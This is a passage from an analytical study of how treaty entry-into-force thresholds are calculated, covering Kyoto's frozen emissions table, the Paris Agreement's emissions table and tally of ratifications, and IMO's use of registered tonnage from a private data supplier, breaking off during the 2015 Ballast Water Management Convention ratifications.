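The table leaves out Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine, four Annex I parties that had not submitted a first national communication by the date of adoption. All four have emission limits in the Protocol. When Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine ratified, each added one to the number of parties but nothing to the share of emissions. Ukraine had been a party to the climate convention only since August 1997. Croatia had joined a year earlier but, according to UNFCCC (2000), had still not submitted an inventory or a communication in 2000.

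Ukraine's is the omission that Depledge considers significant, because its emissions were so large. A table from the Danish Environmental Protection Agency, apparently for 1990, gives it about 919,000 gigagrams of greenhouse gases, compared with 742,000 for the United Kingdom. These figures include other gases, so they overstate the carbon dioxide, but they provide an upper limit. If $u$ is the amount added for Ukraine, the parties other than the United States and Russia could have reached the threshold only if

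$$\frac{6{,}382{,}564 + u}{13{,}728{,}306 + u} \geq 0.55 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u \geq 2{,}595{,}565$$

Leaving Ukraine out of the table slightly increased every other listed country's weight and removed any influence Ukraine might have had over the date of entry into force, but Russia would have been pivotal either way. With Ukraine's 919,000 gigagrams included, the share without the United States and Russia would have been 49.8 per cent, below the required 55. To reach the threshold without them, Ukraine would have needed higher emissions than Russia.

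Belarus and Turkey were also in Annex I but had not joined the climate convention in 1997, so they had no first communication to submit. Kazakhstan is not in the table either, although it counts as an Annex I party for the Protocol's purposes (UNFCCC, 2012). The Protocol defines the group as Annex I "as may be amended", along with countries that volunteer for its commitments, so membership could grow. The emissions total was fixed, however, and a new member's emissions would not have counted toward the threshold. Kazakhstan's omission made no difference in practice because it ratified in 2009, after the Protocol had entered into force.

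The table includes the Czech Republic, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Slovakia, which the Kyoto conference itself added to Annex I. That amendment had not yet taken effect when governments adopted the Protocol, but the secretariat counted the four states, at 1.7 per cent in total. The Protocol's broad definition of an Annex I Party seems to justify this, and the Czech and Slovak governments had announced in 1995 that they would accept the group's commitments.

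The European Community deposited its own instrument on 31 May 2002, together with those of its members. Article 25(4) bars counting it in addition to theirs, so the secretariat's list of ratifications leaves the Community's percentage blank. The rule did not affect whether the treaty had enough parties, because Iceland had already become the 55th. But counting the members' 24.2 per cent a second time would have made the running total appear to pass 55 per cent with Japan's deposit on 4 June 2002.

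A state could also ratify for only part of its territory. Denmark excluded the Faroe Islands and New Zealand excluded Tokelau, and the secretariat credited both with their full percentages. The excluded emissions were tiny, but the Protocol has no rule for dividing a state's share. If an exclusion had been larger, the depositary would have had to either count the full percentage or estimate a smaller one himself.

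### Revisions that changed nothing

Governments kept revising their 1990 figures while the Protocol waited to take effect. Annex I parties had to submit data for 1990 to 1998 in April 2000, and most of those listed by UNFCCC (2005) were still submitting complete series from 1990 onwards in the year the Protocol took effect. Some figures had differed from the table's even before adoption. *Emissions trends by country* (1997), which the environmental group Sierra Club Canada prepared that October from secretariat compilations, gives what appears to be a 1990 figure of 55,445 gigagrams for Sweden. The table has 61,256, about 10 per cent more. The two figures for the United States differ by less than 0.2 per cent.

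According to UNFCCC (2021), Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Slovenia may report their emissions against a base year or period other than 1990. Poland uses 1988. The Protocol let countries in transition to a market economy do the same for their emission limits. Article 25 refers only to 1990, so a country's weight in the threshold and the starting point for its obligations could come from different years.

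No plausible revision to the table could have changed the result. The most important number was Russia's, and with every other figure held constant, the threshold would still have been met in November 2004 if Russia's 1990 emissions had been as low as about 319,000 gigagrams, or 13 per cent of the figure in the table. A lower Russian figure reduces the total as well as the ratifiers' sum, so the share falls slowly. Fixing the table therefore settled very little that was in doubt, but it did prevent an argument. For more than a year the ratifying states stood at 44.4 per cent, and nobody had a reason to reopen the inventories to find the missing points.

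### The case for and against freezing

Freezing the figures also meant that the ratifying states' total share could fall only if a state withdrew its instrument. With updated figures, emissions growth in states outside the treaty could also have lowered it. This was a real possibility, since the Canadian group's comparison shows American emissions rising by 5 per cent and British emissions falling by 7.4 per cent within a few years. From 1998, governments considering ratification could see exactly what each deposit would add. They also had no reason to adjust their inventories to gain influence, because the deadline for reporting 1990 emissions had passed.

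One objection to the frozen table is that the four missing states could not gain weight by reporting late without a separate agreement. The stronger objection is that Russia kept the weight it had in 1990, the last full year before the Soviet Union broke up, however much its economy changed afterwards. Updated figures would have corrected this, but they would also have increased the weight of the United States, whose refusal to ratify had caused the problem. The Paris Agreement later took a middle course, using a table of each country's latest reported emissions, which come from different years.

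Russia's veto resulted mostly from parts of the clause other than the fixed table. The negotiators had confined the calculation to a group in which two countries held more than half the emissions, and every threshold they discussed was too high to reach if both stayed out. With a fixed table, drafters can check for this problem before they adopt a text by removing any two states and adding up the remaining shares. For Kyoto, the secretariat published the table three months after negotiators settled the percentage, and the footnote to ministers had covered the loss of only one party.

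## The Paris Agreement's table of latest reported emissions

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. Its entry-into-force clause uses Kyoto's thresholds of 55 parties and 55 per cent, but the percentage is of global greenhouse gas emissions instead of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions. The change made sense because the Agreement expects every party to make a climate pledge, but it created a problem that Kyoto's negotiators had avoided. Industrialised countries report their emissions every year, but many developing countries had reported only once or twice, each for whatever year its officials had managed to study, so no single year had figures from every government.

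### A total made of reports

Under article 21(1), the Agreement would enter into force on the thirtieth day after at least 55 parties to the climate convention, accounting for "at least an estimated 55 per cent" of total global emissions, had deposited their instruments. For this purpose only, article 21(2) defines that total as the parties' "most up-to-date amount communicated on or before the date of adoption". The total is therefore a sum of government reports, which may cover different years. Like Kyoto's clause, article 21(2) fixes the figures at adoption.

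In paragraph 104 of the decision adopting the Agreement, governments also asked the secretariat to put the total and the percentages on its website the day the Agreement was adopted. The figures were to come from national communications, inventory reports, biennial reports and biennial update reports. The secretariat later printed the table as an annex to UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), dated 29 January, which UNFCCC published with the decision.

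The annex, UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*, gives a total of 37,168,339 gigagrams of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that counts other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. China accounts for 20.09 per cent of this, based on 2005 data, and the United States for 17.89 per cent, based on 2013 data. Almost exactly half the total comes from 2013 figures, and the rest comes from older ones, including 1990 figures for Guatemala, Tanzania and Trinidad and Tobago.

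The table gives "n/a" instead of an emissions figure for Brunei, Equatorial Guinea, Libya, Somalia and South Sudan, so these five countries could add to the count of parties but not to the share of emissions. Palestine has no row because it joined the climate convention after the Paris conference.

The secretariat left out emissions from land use and forestry, as it had for Kyoto, because many governments had not reported them and the others had used different methods. This reduced the weight of countries such as Brazil and Indonesia, where clearing forest causes a large share of emissions. According to a note under the table, the total "does not represent an accurate estimate of global greenhouse gas emissions" and should be used only for article 21.

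### Four doubtful figures

The entry for Niue, a Pacific island state with about 1,500 inhabitants, is 4,422 gigagrams for 1994, which is nearly as much as Iceland's and would be almost 2,900 tonnes per person. The Government of Niue's *Second National Communication* (2014) explains that officials preparing the first communication calculated emissions in tonnes but labelled them as gigagrams, which are a thousand times larger. The correct amount was about 4.4 gigagrams.

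The correction probably came too late for the table. The cover of the second communication is dated 2014, but the database Climate Change Laws of the World lists it as a 2016 submission in *Niue National Communication. NC2* (2016). A programme officer from the climate secretariat was on the team that compiled it, so people in Bonn could have known about the mistake before the Paris conference. Even so, article 21(2) refers to what governments had communicated, and Niue had communicated 4,422, so the entry is correct under the treaty although it is wrong about Niue's emissions. The secretariat's country profile, UNFCCC's *Emissions Summary for Niue*, gives the same number.

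Sierra Leone's entry of 365,107 gigagrams for 2000 is higher than Spain's 322,003 and is almost certainly an error. Macrotrends' *Sierra Leone Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Emissions 1960-2024*, a compilation of statistics, gives about 2,442 gigagrams for the same year, roughly 150 times less. Climate Change Tracker's *Sierra Leone's Greenhouse Gas Emissions* gives 16,200 gigagrams for 2024, when the population was 8.6 million. Divided among that many people, the amount in the table would be 42 tonnes each. Niue's mistake does not explain the figure, because dividing the entry by a thousand leaves 365 gigagrams, which is too low.

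The table lists Côte d'Ivoire at 271,198 gigagrams for 2000, more than Nigeria or Thailand in the same year and eight times neighbouring Ghana's figure for 2012. Nigeria had several times as many people and a large oil industry. The Ivorian figure is probably an error too, though the evidence is weaker than for Sierra Leone because it rests on comparison with other countries' entries. Cameroon's figure of 165,725 gigagrams for 1994 is similarly suspect because it is nearly eight times Kenya's for that year, although Kenya had about twice the population.

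Whether the table is legally correct for these three African countries depends on who made the mistake. If a government reported a wrong number, the table is correct, as it is for Niue. If the secretariat miscopied a correct number, the table departs from article 21(2), and the amount in the original report should prevail. Of the four countries, only Cameroon had ratified by 5 October 2016, the day the ratifiers passed 55 per cent, so the other three's inflated figures enlarged only the denominator and made the threshold harder to reach.

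### China's weight in 2005 and 2012

China's entry distorted the table more than any of these, although it contained no mistake. The secretariat used the latest figure China had communicated, which was ten years old and came from a period of very fast growth. China's next report, its first biennial update report, reached the secretariat in January 2017 and put emissions for 2012 at about 11,896,000 gigagrams, again without land use. Substituting that number and leaving every other entry alone gives

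$$\frac{11{,}896{,}000}{37{,}168{,}339 - 7{,}465{,}862 + 11{,}896{,}000} = \frac{11{,}896{,}000}{41{,}598{,}477} \approx 28.6\%$$

| Party | Year used | Share in the table | Share with China's 2012 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2005 | 20.1% | 28.6% |
| United States | 2013 | 17.9% | 16.0% |
| European Union (28 members) | 2013 | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Russia | 2013 | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| India | 2000 | 4.1% | 3.7% |
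| Japan | 2013 | 3.8% | 3.4% |

The 8.5 points that China gains are more than Russia's whole share, and they change who could have blocked the Agreement. On the official figures, the other parties held 62 per cent without China and the United States, so the treaty could have entered into force even if both had stayed out. A third large emitter, such as Russia, would also have had to stay out to stop it. With China's 2012 figure, the other parties hold only 55.4 per cent, so if China and the United States had both stayed out, any other country with more than about 0.4 per cent could have prevented entry into force. The two governments ratified together, so this situation did not arise, but the drafters' use of an old figure made the treaty less dependent on them than current data would have.

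### The tally of 5 October 2016

The table allows anyone to reconstruct the running total. The shares below use the unrounded amounts.

| Date in 2016 | Deposits | Parties | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April to 1 September | 24 parties, the largest being Cameroon | 24 | 1.1% |
| 3 September | China, United States | 26 | 39.1% |
| 7 to 19 September | Laos, Micronesia, Ukraine | 29 | 40.1% |
| 21 September | 31 parties, including Brazil, Mexico and Argentina | 60 | 47.8% |
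| 23 September to 4 October | Mali, India, New Zealand | 63 | 52.1% |
| 5 October | European Union and seven of its members, Nepal | 72 | 56.8% |
| 5 October | Canada, Bolivia | 74 | 58.8% |

The 31 deposits of 21 September, made at an event Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon hosted in New York, met the condition on the number of parties. *31 Countries Join Paris Agreement at UN High-Level Event* (2016), by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a research organisation, put the share at 47.76 per cent. For 5 October, *UN* (2016), a report by the German broadcaster DW, gives 72 parties and 56.75 per cent, while Harvey's *11 New Ratifications Trigger Paris Agreement Entry into Force* (2016) gives 74 parties and 58.82 per cent. Both are right, because Canada and Bolivia account for the difference and DW's total seems to come from earlier in the day. Rounding the table's entries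 to two decimal places and then adding them gives exactly these three percentages. The secretariat had also added rounded shares for Kyoto. The rounding error was never more than about 0.02 points.

The next UN climate conference was to open in Marrakesh on 7 November, and the Agreement's governing body could meet there only if the treaty was already in force. Cage (2016), in *Paris Agreement Ratification Update*, pointed out that governments therefore had until 7 October to meet the threshold, or the body would first meet in 2017. They met it two days before the deadline.

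### Counting the European Union when seven members had ratified

Cage expected the European Union's ratification to bring in 28 states with over 12 per cent of emissions. The EU deposited its instrument on 5 October 2016, but only seven members deposited theirs at the same time: Austria, France, Germany, Hungary, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia. Article 21(4) repeats Kyoto's rule against counting a regional organisation's instrument in addition to those of its members. All fifteen members had deposited their Kyoto instruments with the European Community's in 2002, but in 2016 the depositary had to deal with 21 members that had not ratified.

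One could read article 21(4) in two ways:

- The organisation's instrument adds no emissions, and only the members that have ratified count. The seven contribute 4.6 per cent, and the total for 5 October is 58.8 per cent.
- The organisation's instrument brings in the emissions of all 28 members, and the seven cannot be added on top. The EU contributes 12.1 per cent, and the total is 66.3 per cent.

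The published totals fit only the members-only reading. The secretariat counted the EU as one of the 74 parties, which article 21(4) does not seem to allow for the threshold, but the 73 parties left without it were still far more than the required 55.

There is a reasonable case for counting all 28 members. Under article 20, an organisation that joins without any of its members takes on all the Agreement's obligations. If the EU had joined alone, it would have been bound to act on the emissions of its whole territory, so it seems odd to treat those emissions as if nobody had accepted responsibility for them. The EU is also a party to the climate convention in its own right, and the secretariat's table has a figure for it, though only in a footnote.

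The members-only count still looks like the better one. According to the footnote that gives the EU's 12.08 per cent, the EU's emissions are "not counted as additional to those of the member States", and the rows that make up the total belong to states. If the EU's instrument brought in Poland's or Italy's emissions, states whose parliaments had not yet approved the Agreement could help bring it into force. The members-only count was also safer for the depositary, because the ratifiers passed 55 per cent under both readings, and by using the lower total the secretariat left nobody with a reason to object.

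The choice would have been harder to avoid if France and Germany had needed more time. Without their instruments, the members-only total on 5 October would have been 54.94 per cent, just short of the 55 per cent threshold, while counting the whole EU would still have given 66.3 per cent. Whether the treaty was in force in time for Marrakesh would then have depended on a legal question that its text leaves open.

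The EU's own instrument added nothing to the percentage. France and Germany alone would have taken the total from 52.1 to 56.0 percent. The EU's decision to go ahead before all its members had joined may still have helped politically, since it let seven governments deposit together without waiting for the rest. EUbusiness' *Paris Agreement threshold for entering into force reached* (2016) reports that Climate Action Network Europe, an environmental coalition, credited that decision with helping to bring the Agreement into force early.

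### Whether the flaws changed the date

The doubtful entries did not affect the date on which the threshold was met. On 4 October the ratifying states accounted for 19,375,908 gigagrams, or 52.1 per cent of the world total. If Niue is corrected, Macrotrends' figure is used for Sierra Leone and Côte d'Ivoire is removed, the world total falls to about 36.5 million gigagrams and the ratifiers' share rises to 53.0 per cent. Removing Côte d'Ivoire overcorrects, and even so the threshold would not have been met until the next day.

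The missing countries could not have delayed entry into force either. The ratifiers' share on 5 October would have fallen below 55 per cent only if the states outside the Agreement had another 2.6 million gigagrams of emissions, almost as much as Russia's whole entry. Libya, Equatorial Guinea and South Sudan together emitted far less than that. Removing Cameroon's entry would have lowered the final share by only about 0.2 points.

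China's old figure may have delayed the Agreement's entry into force by three days. With the 2012 figure, the ratifiers would have held 53.3 per cent after the event of 21 September and 57.0 per cent after India's deposit on 2 October, so the Agreement would have entered into force on 1 November instead of 4 November. This calculation updates only China's entry. Indonesia, Iran and Saudi Arabia, which had not ratified, also had entries for 2000 that were far out of date, and updating them would have lowered the ratifiers' share. The earlier date holds as long as revisions to such entries add less than about 1.5 million gigagrams to the total, which is roughly the size of India's entry. Their combined growth could have come close to that, so a fully updated table might have produced either date.

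None of this casts doubt on the official date, because article 21(2) refers to the reported amounts, and China's 2012 emissions had not yet been reported. Proof in 2017 that the ratifiers had held 55 per cent of actual emissions by 2 October 2016 would not have changed that date.

### What "estimated" does for the depositary

Kyoto's clause required "at least 55 per cent", without the word "estimated". The secretariat's lawyers also omitted the word when they restated the Paris condition in UNFCCC's April 2016 legal note. They may have thought it unimportant, since article 21(2) had already fixed the figures. If the word does have an effect, there are at least three possibilities.

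The most modest explanation for the word "estimated" is that it protects the result from later challenge. The figures come from reports of uneven quality, and the word makes clear that the governments knew this when they adopted the text. A state that did not want the treaty in force could not then argue that better measurements put the ratifiers at 54 per cent. Article 21(2) does not fully rule out that argument, because it defines only the world total. The threshold also depends on each party's emissions, which "estimated" helps to cover.

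Somalia and Brunei, which have no figures in the table, ratified before October 2016, and the secretariat added nothing for either. A broader reading would let the Secretary-General, as depositary, fill such gaps. If the ratifiers stood at 54.9 per cent and Libya joined, for example, he could take an estimate of Libya's emissions from a scientific body, since the table has no figure for Libya either. He had to find data in much the same way under the Montreal Protocol, which did not define "estimated global consumption". But an outside estimate is not an amount that a party has communicated, and it would have to be added to the total as well as to the ratifiers' sum.

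The word "estimated" might also allow a margin, so that 54.94 per cent, the total without France and Germany, could pass as "an estimated 55". Many people would round it that way. But "at least" suggests a strict minimum, and it is hard to see where a margin would stop. If 54.94 is enough, someone will ask whether 54.6 is too. An impartial depositary who rounded up would also be siding with the states that want the treaty in force, and states outside it could reasonably dispute the date it took effect. The word is probably more useful for defending a total above the threshold than for excusing one below it.

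The Secretary-General did not have to explain his reading of article 21(1). His notice, the United Nations' *Entry into Force* (2016), reports that the conditions "were met" on 5 October and quotes the article, including the word "estimated". It gives no percentage, list of states or source for the figures. On the same day, the climate secretariat announced in UNFCCC's *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force* (2016) that its online tracker showed more than 55 per cent. A government that wanted to challenge the notice would have had to add up the figures in the table itself, and would have found the ratifiers 3.8 points above the threshold.

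## Registered tonnage as the measure of a shipping nation

A treaty weighted by shipping tonnage has to assign each ship to a state, which the climate treaties never had to do. A ship can be registered in Liberia, fly the Liberian flag and come under Liberian safety law while its owners live in Athens or New York. The main authority on how to assign such ships is a 1960 opinion of the International Court of Justice about a disputed committee election.

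### The election of 1959

The IMCO convention of 1948 set up a Maritime Safety Committee of fourteen members. Under article 28(a), the Assembly of member states elected the fourteen from nations with "an important interest in maritime safety", and at least eight had to be "the largest ship-owning nations". When the Assembly first met in January 1959, the Secretary-General gave it a list of member states' fleets from the 1958 tables of Lloyd's Register, a London body that inspects and classifies ships. Liberia ranked third by registered tonnage and Panama eighth.

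Liberia and Panama ran open registers, or flags of convenience, on which foreign owners could enter their ships. The United Kingdom proposed a separate vote on each country, in the order of the list by registered tonnage, until eight had won a majority. Liberia lost by fourteen votes to eleven and Panama by fourteen to nine, and the countries ninth and tenth on the list took the seats. Nobody disputed the tonnage figures, but the British delegate argued that the ships had to really belong to the country concerned. The American delegate objected to excluding two nations that together had 15 per cent of the world's active fleet. At Liberia's suggestion, the Assembly asked the Court whether the committee was validly constituted.

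### Registration or ownership

In *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the International Court of Justice advised, by nine votes to five, that the Committee had not been constituted in accordance with the organization's convention. Several governments had argued that the word "elected" left the Assembly free to judge each candidate. The Court noted that "elected" had replaced "selected" in the last days of drafting, apparently without discussion. It read "shall be the largest ship-owning nations" as an order, and thought that a nation with one of the eight largest fleets necessarily had an important interest in safety. It therefore concluded that the Assembly only had to identify those eight nations.

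That left the meaning of "ship-owning". The Court saw two serious possibilities: the ships on a state's register, or the ships that its nationals beneficially owned, meaning that they were the real owners behind whatever companies held the title. Norway proposed a way of calculating the second:

$$\text{owned}_i = F_i - A_i + B_i$$

Here $F_i$ is the tonnage under state $i$'s flag, $A_i$ is the foreign-owned part of it, and $B_i$ is the tonnage that the state's nationals own under other flags. The register gives $F_i$, but finding $A_i$ and $B_i$ requires tracing the shareholders behind every merchant ship in the world.

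The Court chose registration, partly on the basis of usage. Safety conventions since 1910 had commonly treated a ship as belonging to the state that registered it. Lloyd's Register for 1948, the year governments adopted the IMCO convention, listed registered tonnage under the heading "Countries where owned". The Court also relied on the organisation's own practice of basing members' dues mainly on registered tonnage. This is weaker evidence, because the Assembly adopted that rule four days after the disputed election and may have chosen registered tonnage only because the figures were readily available.

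The Court's stronger argument was that registered tonnage is "practical, certain and capable of easy application". Against the British government's position, it cited that government's own delegate, who had told the Assembly that looking into the nationality of shareholders would be "an unnecessarily complicated criterion". The Court added that IMCO needed the cooperation of the states with jurisdiction over most of the world's ships. This need for cooperation is perhaps the best reason to use registration in a treaty threshold as well, because a shipping treaty works through the flag state, which inspects the ship and issues its certificates. The owner's home state may have no power over the ship.

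The opinion also covered the weighted threshold in article 60, which required seven states that each "have" a million gross tons. The French and Spanish texts use the same verb there as for the "ship-owning nations" of article 28. Nobody disputed that article 60 meant registered tonnage, which the Court called "an automatic criterion" for fixing when the convention came into force. The UN's lawyers confirmed that nobody had considered adjusting the Lloyd's figures for ownership when they checked the threshold in 1958. No better authority exists on how to attribute ships for this purpose, although the opinion was only advisory and the Court was not deciding a dispute about article 60.

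Two of the five dissenters gave reasons. Klaestad (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad*, argued that a vote with only one lawful result is not an election, so the Assembly could judge for itself who had an important interest in safety. He expressed no view on what "ship-owning" meant. Moreno Quintana (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana*, argued that registering a ship and owning a fleet were different things, and that a flag should reflect a genuine link between the ship and the country's economy, as a 1958 convention on the high seas required. He also objected that the majority relied decisively on tables published by a private organisation, which the convention governing the election never mentioned.

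His test would suit a treaty meant to bind the people who profit from shipping. It would be hard to use in a threshold, because the depositary needs a number on a particular day and cannot assess whether several thousand links are genuine. The objection to private tables is harder to dismiss, because IMO's later conventions have the same omission.

### From Lloyd's Register to S&P Global

The International Convention on Tonnage Measurement of Ships of 1969 has a typical tonnage threshold. Article XVII, as published by the legal database i-law, provides for entry into force 24 months after acceptance by at least 25 states whose fleets make up at least 65 per cent of "the gross tonnage of the world's merchant shipping". The convention entered into force in July 1982. The article includes no table of tonnage, gives no source for the figures and does not define merchant shipping, so IMO has to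 get the figures from elsewhere. IMO's Secretary-General is the depositary of most IMO conventions, so the same organisation receives the instruments and obtains the data.

S&P Global, an American financial data company, probably supplies the data to IMO today. According to the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sources for maritime statistics*, Lloyd's Register published its *Statistical Tables* from 1878 to 1991 and *World Fleet Statistics* from 1992, which IHS Fairplay later sold by subscription. Krzyzak (2019), in *The International Maritime Organization (IMO)*, a presentation by a data specialist at the company, traces its lineage from Lloyd's Register Fairplay to IHS and then IHS Markit. S&P Global took over IHS Markit in 2022. EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, names "IHS Markit – S&P Global Market Intelligence" as the source of the ship data in Equasis, a public safety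 database, for the 2022 fleet. EMSA's statement concerns Equasis, however, and IMO could have made other arrangements since.

The supplier has also had to settle questions the treaties left open, such as which ships to count. According to Krzyzak, the figures sent to IMO cover self-propelled seagoing vessels of over 100 gross tons, whether in service, laid up or under repair. They exclude naval ships, yachts, drilling units, ships under construction and vessels that work only in harbours or inland waters. Some of the tonnages were measured under the 1969 convention and others under national rules, so the total mixes two scales.

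Under a bareboat charter, a company leases a ship without its crew, and the ship may fly the charterer's flag for the length of the lease while staying on the owner's register. Krzyzak lists such ships as excluded from the tonnage of both the country they leave and the country they join. This prevents double counting, but it seems to remove the ships from the world total too.

### Two sets of figures a year

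According to IMO's *Entry into force still unconfirmed* (2015), IMO normally receives tonnage data twice a year. It uses the figures as at 31 December for treaty purposes and those as at 30 June to calculate members' dues. Governments have until 31 October to confirm their tonnage.

Krzyzak describes how this confirmation worked in 2019. On 1 July the company sent each flag state a list of the ships it believed were under that flag on 30 June. Governments had until the end of August to accept or correct the list, the company had until the end of October to settle any differences, and the agreed figures went to IMO in early November. That year 168 flag administrations supplied data, including some outside IMO, such as Micronesia.

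All of this checking is for the June figures. Neither IMO nor Krzyzak mentions a similar exercise for the December figures, which decide whether a treaty enters into force. The December figures presumably reflect the corrections made in the autumn, but governments have less opportunity to object to them. An instrument that arrives in November may also be counted, at first, using figures almost eleven months old.

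IMO members' dues depend partly on their tonnage, which gives governments a reason not to exaggerate it. In 2018 members paid £31.8 million in assessed contributions, including £4.9 million from Panama and £3.1 million each from Liberia and the Marshall Islands. If tonnage alone had determined dues, one per cent of the world fleet would have cost a state about £320,000 that year. The true figure is lower because the formula also includes a flat charge and each state's ability to pay. This cost is enough to discourage careless overstatement, but it would not deter a government that badly wanted a treaty in force. It also gives every government a small incentive to leave ships out.

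### Shares that change without a ratification

Because IMO uses current data, a treaty's share of world tonnage can change without any government acting. The figures below come from the status tables IMO printed on 7 February 2017, 19 January 2018 and 4 August 2021. The first three treaties had the same number of parties throughout.

| Treaty | Parties | 2017 | 2018 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
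| London Convention on dumping at sea, 1972 | 87 | 60.44% | 60.03% | 57.71% |
| Protocol of 1976 on the oil pollution compensation fund | 31 | 51.84% | 52.19% | 53.83% |
| Convention on hazardous cargoes (HNS), 1996 | 14 | 13.65% | 13.83% | 15.58% |
| Protocol of 2002 on liability to passengers | 27, 28, 31 | 44.54% | 44.41% | 43.87% |

The London Convention's parties lost 2.73 points in four and a half years. That could have happened because owners moved 2.73 per cent of the world's tonnage from their flags to others. It would also have happened if the parties' fleets had stayed the same size while the rest of the world's grew by 12 per cent:

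$$\frac{60.44}{60.44 + 39.56 \times 1.12} \approx 57.7\%$$

The cause was probably a mix of these, and the tables do not separate them. The passenger liability protocol gained four parties, but its share of world tonnage still fell because the new parties' ships did not make up for the relative decline in the existing parties' fleets.

These treaties are only illustrations, since three of them were already in force and the HNS convention has further conditions. But a new treaty might need 60 per cent and have the same 87 parties as the London Convention. If the last of them had ratified in January 2018, the treaty would have met the threshold by 0.03 percentage points, but if that state had ratified in August 2021, the treaty would have fallen short by more than two points. Kyoto used a fixed table, so the date on which a state deposited its ratification did not affect its weight.

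Owners can also change flags quickly. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit*, an article on the nationality of ships, describes how little-known registers have grown suddenly as "dark" ships, which hide their movements, look for new flags. Some large registers had removed such ships at the request of states imposing sanctions. A sanctions dispute can therefore change a state's weight in an unrelated treaty on pollution or safety.

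### When the share passes the threshold between deposits

The 1976 fund protocol's figures show that a real treaty could pass its threshold without a new ratification, as the five-state example did. If a treaty with those 31 parties had needed 53 per cent, it would have been short in January 2018 and past the threshold by August 2021, with no new instrument in between. The waiting period has to start on some date, and there are four candidates:

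- the day a ship's registration took the share past 53 per cent
- the 31 December to which the first sufficient figures relate
- the day IMO received or announced those figures
- the day the next state deposited an instrument

The wording of the 1969 convention suggests that the tonnage threshold is met on the day the necessary ships are registered. Its 24 months run from the date on which enough governments have accepted, with fleets that "constitute" 65 per cent of the world total, and fleets constitute that share as soon as enough ships are registered. The Court's phrase "automatic criterion" supports this reading, as does the International Law Commission's view that a treaty takes effect when its conditions are met, whether or not the depositary has noticed. However, nobody could prove the date, because ships join and leave registers all the time, and a share close to 65 per cent might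 cross the threshold several times between one set of figures and the next.

IMO's practice suggests that a tonnage condition is met on the day of a deposit, but only where that deposit carried the share over the threshold. IMO's record of its treaties says the conditions for two 1988 protocols on ship safety were met on 2 February 1999, and an early February date is easier to explain by a deposit than by half-yearly statistics. In December 2015, when IMO thought that three deposits might have completed the ballast water convention's threshold, it wanted tonnage figures from the time of those deposits and counted the twelve-month wait from 24 November. According to ECO Magazine's *IMO*, a news report on the result, the verified figures were as of 31 December 2015. They fell short of the threshold, so IMO did not have to decide whether December's data could prove that a condition was met in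 November.

The clause is meant to ensure that enough of the world's fleet is covered, so it seems a poor reading to say that only a deposit can complete the threshold. One could argue for that reading from this practice, because the clause counts governments' acts. But if the parties' share then grew past the threshold without a new ratification, the treaty would enter into force only when another state ratified, even one with no ships, and never if none did.

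No treaty text or recorded practice settles which date counts. The 31 December date is probably the best answer, since IMO already uses that day's figures for treaties and it is the first day on which anyone can show that the condition held. It would also give shipowners a known date from which to prepare, at most a year after the threshold was actually crossed. But if a tanker sank between the two possible dates of entry into force of a liability convention, its victims would have good reason to argue for the earlier one.

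IMO's safety conventions avoid the problem in their rules for amendments. Amendments to the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea usually take effect unless a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object before a stated day. The depositary therefore has to measure the objectors' fleets only once, on a date known in advance. Objections have been so few that the tonnage was never in question. An entry-into-force clause could similarly require the share to be tested every 31 December, with the waiting period starting in the first year it meets the threshold.

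### Relying on a private supplier

IMO's 2015 notice gives no reasons for the arrangement with IHS, but they are fairly clear. Calculating a percentage of world tonnage requires a figure for every fleet, including those of states outside IMO, with each ship counted once. IHS was well placed to compile these figures because it issued the identification numbers that IMO requires ships to carry, under a scheme that Lloyd's Register had started in the 1960s. It could check a government's list against information from insurers, port inspectors, classification societies and ships' tracking signals. Using an outside source also meant that governments did not supply the figures that determined their own influence over the treaty.

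In 2015 an Interpol inquiry led to the discovery that 73 of the 84 ships listed under the flag of the Democratic Republic of Congo had fraudulent registrations. The company then tightened its procedures and found false registrations under the flags of Fiji, Micronesia and others, more than 300 ships in all, of which 50 remained by August 2019. Those ships had no valid nationality and should not have added to any state's weight, though their effect on world shares must have been small in a database of over 200,000 vessels.

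The company mostly benefits commercially from accuracy, because it sells the same data to the shipping industry. Krzyzak openly says the company also gains contacts in every flag administration, invitations to IMO meetings that competitors do not receive, and better records than theirs. These advantages also make it hard to replace. Its customers presumably include shipowners, some of whom would prefer a costly treaty to stay out of force, though there is no sign that this has affected the figures.

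A government can correct the list of its own ships, but it cannot easily check the world total, which also depends on every other country's list. When IMO doubted the figures in 2015, its Secretary-General asked for a complete verification, and the company that had supplied them carried it out.

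## The Ballast Water Management Convention, 2015 to 2016

Governments adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention at IMO in February 2004. Ships take on ballast water to stay stable and pump it out at another port, along with whatever was living in it. Zebra mussels travelled this way from the Black Sea to western Europe and North America. The convention requires ships to manage the water to stop spreading such species, and most ships need an onboard treatment system to comply. It was to enter into force twelve months after ratification by at least 30 states with a combined 35 per cent of world merchant tonnage.

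By November 2015 the convention had 44 parties, well over the required number, but they held only about 32.8 per cent of the tonnage. Panama, with about 18 per cent, could have met the tonnage threshold alone by joining, as could Singapore, Malta or Greece. None of them had joined, so the outcome depended on states with small fleets.

### Three ratifications in four days

Morocco deposited its instrument on 23 November, and IMO put the 45 parties' share of world tonnage at 32.93 per cent. Indonesia followed the next day. According to Seatrade Maritime News' *Another BWM sign-up at IMO Assembly, where new secretary-general confirmed* (2015), IMO's outgoing Secretary-General, Koji Sekimizu, then announced that the convention would enter into force on 24 November 2016, provided that Indonesia's fleet made up the missing 2.07 percentage points. An IMO spokesperson told the publication to expect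 the result of the check on Indonesia's tonnage later that week. Ghana deposited its instrument on 26 November, bringing the number of parties to 47.

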